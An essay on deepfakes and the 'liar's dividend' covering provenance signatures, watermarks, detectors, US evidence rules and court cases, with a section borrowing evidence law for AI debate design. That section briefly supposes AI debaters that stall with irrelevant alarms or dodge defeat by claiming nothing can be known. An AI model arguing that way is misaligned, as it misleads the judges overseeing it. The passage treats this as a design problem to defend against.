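Political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the dividend in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about a real incident in which one of four politicians said something insensitive or embarrassing, or in two experiments watched a video of it. Some then saw a statement, invented by the researchers, in which the politician called the story false. One version stressed how hard it is to know what to believe, and the other blamed political opponents.

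After written stories, both versions raised support for the politician. Averaged across the experiments, the increase was 0.17 standard deviations with the first version and 0.21 with the second. In the first experiment, about 44% of readers said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician cried fake. Crying fake also worked better than apologising, and at least as well as a plain denial.

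When people saw the same remarks on video, claiming they were fake had no clear effect in three of four comparisons. The exception came in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in February 2021, which may explain the change. But an election had also just taken place, and partisan feeling was probably stronger. These comparisons were made before ordinary people could produce a convincing fake video, so genuine videos may be less effective against false claims of fakery today.

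Politicians in these experiments gained support even though belief in the scandals did not fall consistently, so some people may have believed the story and supported the politician anyway. According to *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a summary of the research, the same team found in another experiment that fact-checking can eliminate the gain.

A careful judge would pay little attention to the denial. If guilty people and framed people both say "fake" every time, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1. Any doubt about a recording should come from how often people forge such recordings and from signs of forgery in this one.

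Telling people about forgery does not make them careful in this way. In an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, reported in *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some participants videos about what the AI tools ChatGPT and Midjourney can produce. Those participants then called more news items false, including genuine ones, but were no better at distinguishing false news from true.

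### Recordings that kept people honest

Regina Rini argues that recordings support testimony in two ways. Sometimes a recording corrects a false account directly. Far more often, nobody consults a recording, but speakers are careful because one might exist. If speakers can dismiss any recording as fake, both effects weaken, and testimony becomes less reliable too, even in cases without any recording.

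A Minneapolis case shows the direct kind of correction. In May 2020 the city's police announced that a man had died after a "medical incident during police interaction". A video that 17-year-old Darnella Frazier took on her phone showed an officer kneeling on the neck of the man, George Floyd, for about nine minutes. A jury later convicted the officer of murder.

Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks Rini and others exaggerate how much the technology itself ever guaranteed authenticity. Photographers have been able to fake pictures since the nineteenth century, and most stayed honest because they risked disapproval and lost work if caught. His point about history seems right, but such norms do little to restrain a litigant who can fake evidence on a phone.

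Fear of forgery may also stop people from making genuine records. Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras* reports that the policymaking body for the US federal courts cited deepfakes in opposing two bills that would allow cameras in courtrooms. But without official footage, people would have less to compare fake footage of a hearing against.

### Signing a photograph

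One remedy is to mark genuine recordings when someone makes them, so that nobody has to spot the fakes. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology companies and news organisations. In a camera that supports it:

1. the camera computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image;
2. it adds details such as the device and the time;
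3. it signs the hash and the details with a secret key stored in the device;
4. anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature against a public certificate.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed this exact file. Signing costs the photographer almost nothing once the camera supports it, while a forger needs the key, however good the image software. Cheaper image generation does not shrink this difference in cost, which is the kind Sanchirico's argument depends on.

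The signature doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a forger can point a signing camera at a screen that shows a fake. In September 2025, a photographer also found that a Nikon camera would sign an image it had not taken if he combined it with another picture in multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked its certificates, so genuine photographs lost their proof along with any false ones.

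Most genuine pictures have no signature, and many that do lose it when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file. When The Washington Post uploaded a signed AI-made video to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin. Signing can also be dangerous for people who film soldiers or police, because the signed record may help identify the person filming.

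### Watermarks, detectors and human eyes

Watermarks instead mark what AI made. Google's hidden watermark exposed the employee badge in the food-delivery hoax. Finding a watermark is good evidence that an image came from a particular company's tool, and checking takes seconds. But a missing watermark proves little, because many tools add none and researchers have repeatedly found ways to remove them. A watermark can also discredit genuine evidence. Google adds one to some real photographs edited with its AI tools, and someone who learned to copy a watermark could add it to a genuine picture to make people doubt it.

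People are poor at spotting fakes unaided. A 2024 review of 56 studies put their average accuracy at detecting deepfakes at about 55%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. In a Microsoft quiz reported in 2025, about 12,500 people judged roughly 287,000 images and were right 62% of the time. Microsoft said its detection software was right more than 95% of the time on the same images.

Detection software does worse outside the laboratory. In 2025 tests on deepfakes that had circulated online the year before, open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on a standard performance measure than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. The fakes in these tests are now old. In October 2026 OpenAI and Meta, which both make image generators, warned that deepfakes could make it harder for US courts to establish what is genuine, according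 to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

Even an excellent detector will wrongly flag many genuine images if most images are genuine. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 images are fake and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 19 of the fakes and 49 genuine images, so 72% of the images it flags are genuine. Anyone who wants to dismiss one of those 49 can then cite the detector's result as evidence that it is fake.

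Diamantis and colleagues argue that detection will eventually fail altogether. For example, soon after researchers found that deepfaked faces blinked at unnatural rates, the makers of deepfakes corrected the blinking. Every published test gives forgers something to train against, and retraining a generator takes less ingenuity than inventing a new test. Diamantis and colleagues base their argument partly on an older kind of generator, which learns by trying to fool a built-in detector. Many newer image generators work differently, but a forger can still produce new versions until one passes the test. A secret detector should stay effective longer, though a litigant has good reason to object to a test they can't examine.

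### What a US court asks for

US federal courts set a low bar for authenticity. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the video is what the party claims. Testimony from someone who knows the scene is usually enough, and the jury decides how much to believe. This standard lets in genuine evidence from people who cannot afford an expert, but also good forgeries.

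The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to these rules, has a working draft of a stricter one, Rule 901(c). It has two steps:

1. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree.
2. The party offering the item must then show the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The first step guards against the liar's dividend, because merely calling a video a deepfake would achieve nothing. In the second step, a witness's word that the video is real would not ordinarily be enough, since the witness may have been fooled too.

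Much depends on what judges initially require from someone who claims that evidence is a deepfake. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* describes a survey of 931 federal judges. Of those who had never encountered a deepfake challenge, 82% would require some initial showing. When judges described what would satisfy them, 42% of the answers called for minimal evidence, such as a sworn statement, and only 3% called for an expert. If a sworn statement is enough, a liar can challenge a genuine video by lying under oath and risking punishment. Requiring an expert may prevent an honest defendant who can't afford one from challenging a forgery.

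The committee decided in May 2026 that the new rule was not warranted for now and planned to keep a draft ready in case that changed. It also held back Rule 707, a separate proposal on the reliability of openly AI-generated evidence, such as the output of a program that compares two works of art. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October on whether either rule is needed. By autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

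The committee waited partly because courts have seen few examples. Only 15 of the 931 judges surveyed had met a deepfake challenge. But that count misses forgeries that nobody suspected, since nobody would have challenged them. In one Texas case, a confidential informant gave prosecutors false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment. The government later dropped the charges without explanation, and it came out in open court that the evidence was false only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that nobody has established that AI made the evidence, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination exposed it. The rule-makers learned of the case because one judge mentioned it in the survey.

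So far, judges have mostly denied litigants the liar's dividend. In 2024 a New York appeals court upheld a lower court's decision to give heavy weight to videos that one party said could be deepfakes, because there was clear evidence that they were reliable. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. In a civil case against the city of Troy, New York, however, a defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but a judge reversed the judgment.

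Courts can also keep out general warnings about forgery. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that barred a defendant from showing jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. The demonstration would have shown only that forgery is easy, whereas a perfect reasoner would want to know how often people forge messages, as in the receipt calculation. The Canadian experiment also suggests that such lessons make people doubt true and false items alike.

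### A witness who did not blink

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, was one of the first reported US cases in which a judge found that a party had submitted deepfakes. In March 2025 the plaintiffs, who represented themselves, asked for a ruling in their favour without a trial. Their exhibits included two videos of a supposed witness, Geri Haas.

eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes Judge Victoria Kolakowski's reasons for rejecting them. The speaker was monotone, the picture looped, and the mouth did not match the words. The judge also compared the videos with another exhibit, which appeared to show a real conversation with Haas, and found a different accent, rhythm and set of gestures. In a doorbell-camera picture, a man appeared in colour against a black-and-white background. One plaintiff tried to blame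 Haas for the video, but its metadata, the technical details stored in the file, named an iPhone too old to run Apple's AI features.

Most of these flaws came from crude forgery, and better software would remove them. The recording of the real conversation was a sounder check because the judge could compare the video with it, but a forger could use the same recording to copy Haas's voice and gestures. The metadata was weaker evidence, since people can edit it and an old phone can store a video made elsewhere. The judge relied on the metadata only by assuming it was accurate.

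Judge Kolakowski suspected other exhibits but wrote that she did "not have the time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them. She could leave them unresolved because the fakes she had already identified were enough to end the case, but a judge facing only one careful forgery would not be able to leave it unresolved.

She dismissed the case in September 2025 and refused to reconsider in November. She did not refer the plaintiffs to prosecutors, calling a referral "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial". The dismissal also threw out any part of their claim that was true. That is a heavy penalty for someone with a good case, but it would have made little difference to someone who was going to lose anyway.

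Fines or prison can deter such a person, but only if they are very large compared with the gain. Suppose a successful forgery brings in $20,000 and there is a 5% chance of getting caught. The forger's expected gain before any penalty is $19,000, so the penalty has to be worth more than $380,000 for the forger to expect a loss. If examiners caught half of all forgeries, a penalty of just over $20,000 would be enough. Penalties cannot replace authentication, because the size of the penalty needed depends on how often examiners catch forgeries.

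### Older ways of checking

Diamantis and colleagues argue that most proposals for keeping deepfakes out of court assume that fakes will always have a detectable flaw. Banning deepfakes outright would run into free-speech protections in the United States and would not stop a determined litigant. Courts have several older methods that work even if a fake looks perfect.

A *chain of custody* is a record of everyone who has held an item since someone collected it. Keeping one takes little more than careful paperwork, and it shows that nobody swapped the item on the way to court. The record doesn't cover earlier events, so the Texas informant's evidence could have had an unbroken chain from the moment prosecutors received it and still have been false.

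Cross-examination tests the person who made or supplied the evidence. The landlord's daughter in Dawu changed her story about the meters under questioning, and then confessed. But questioning takes hours of skilled work, and many disputes never reach a hearing. It also fails when the witness sincerely believes a forgery is real, because the witness isn't lying.

Independent records, such as a security firm's door log or a phone company's location data, can contradict a perfect fake. But getting them may require a court order, and there may be no independent record of what was said in a private conversation. Phone data might show that the camera and the person filmed were in the same place, but not what that person said.

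These methods make a court fairly resistant to forgery when both sides have lawyers, time and access to records. Diamantis and colleagues also expect jurors to become shrewder about recordings. Tulin and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, though their participants judged news items on their own, whereas jurors hear from both sides. The optimism in *Deepest Fakes* is hardest to accept for small claims, complaints to rental companies and chatbot answers, where nobody questions a witness.

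### Rules of evidence for AI debates

Debates between AI systems are more like trials than like most other arguments, so their designers may learn from courts' rules. Evidence law admits anything relevant by default, with exceptions for material that is likely to mislead a person or waste time. Rule 403, for instance, lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of confusion or delay substantially outweighs its value.

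A debate designer could borrow such exceptions by training debaters not to use certain arguments, or by having a mediator remove those arguments before the judge reads the debate. This might help against a debater who stalls by raising one alarming but irrelevant problem after another. The draft Rule 901(c) would also work well in debate. A debater who calls a document forged would have to give a specific reason, and the other debater would then have to show where the document came from. This would make it harder to avoid losing by arguing that nobody can know anything.

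The parallel has limits. Some rules of evidence protect things other than truth, such as a client's confidence in a lawyer, and the people who wrote the rest may have been wrong about what misleads jurors. Courts have used these rules for a long time but seldom learn which verdicts were correct, whereas debate designers can test a rule on questions with known answers. Courts also have powers that a debate lacks unless its designers provide them, most importantly the power to make outsiders hand over records.

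### A proof that needs no author

If a computer can check the proof of a mathematical claim, it does not matter who produced it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

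No person could read 17 million lines carefully, but nobody had to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. The proof would have been just as good if a convicted forger had sent it anonymously. With any proof of this kind, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and that the proof adds no extra assumptions, but this takes far less reading. A forger can generate a million false proofs at almost no cost, and the checker will reject them all. In the terms of the receipt calculation, the chance that a false claim has a document that passes is practically zero, however many people try.

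This works because a theorem follows from a few agreed assumptions, and everything the checker needs is in the file. "Zuckerberg signed this contract" does not follow from any assumptions about numbers. A computer could prove that if the door log is accurate, the technician was in the building for 90 minutes, but it could not prove that the log is accurate, because that depends on what happened at the door.

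Some factual claims come closer to the mathematical case. Anyone can repeat a measurement of the boiling point of water or rerun a published calculation, so forged results do not survive a check. A published hash can also prove that a document existed by a certain date. If a newspaper had printed the hash of Ceglia's contract in 2003, a forger in 2010 could not have produced a different contract to match it, though the hash would not have shown that the signatures were genuine. But most disputes in courts and newsrooms are about single events that nobody can rerun, and few people publish a hash of a contract on the day they sign it.

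### Who cannot get a signature

If courts and fact-checkers accept only signed recordings, they will stop most forgeries, but they will also exclude many genuine recordings. Suppose people submit 900 genuine recordings and 100 forged ones. Police forces, companies and news agencies made 300 of the genuine recordings, and 70% of those have a valid signature. Private individuals made the other 600, and 10% of those have one. Forgers get a valid signature on 2% of their fakes, for example by filming a screen. The table shows what follows from these invented numbers.

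| Rule | Genuine, from organisations | Genuine, from individuals | Forged | Share of accepted recordings that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 300 | 600 | 100 | 90% |
| Accept only signed recordings | 210 | 60 | 2 | 99% |

The strict rule excludes 630 genuine recordings to stop 98 forgeries, or about six for every forgery. It makes sense only if accepting a forgery does more than about six times as much harm as losing a genuine recording. The rule is easier to justify where forgery is common. If half of all recordings were forged and the signing rates stayed the same, it would exclude only 0.7 genuine recordings for each forgery it stopped.

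Individuals lose 90% of their genuine recordings as evidence, while organisations lose 30%. In a dispute between a tenant and a property company, a genuine recording made by the company would be seven times as likely to be acceptable as one made by the tenant, whichever of them was telling the truth.

A less wasteful rule would treat a missing signature as a reason for doubt and look for other support. In the example, 87% of the unsigned recordings are genuine, so most would pass a test that requires a recording to be more likely genuine than not. If half of all recordings were forged, only 42% of the unsigned ones would be genuine, and a recording would need a little more evidence to pass. Phone records twice as likely to turn up for a genuine recording as for a forged one would raise the probability that it is genuine to 59%.

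People without signatures find it harder to be believed as signing spreads. If 95% of genuine recordings had a signature and one recording in ten was still a forgery, only 31% of the unsigned recordings would be genuine. Someone with an old phone would then start out under suspicion, even though forgery was no more common than before.

Darnella Frazier's video of George Floyd's death had no signature, and a rule that required one would have excluded it. At the trial she testified about what she had filmed, other bystanders described the same events, and police body cameras and security cameras had recorded parts of them.
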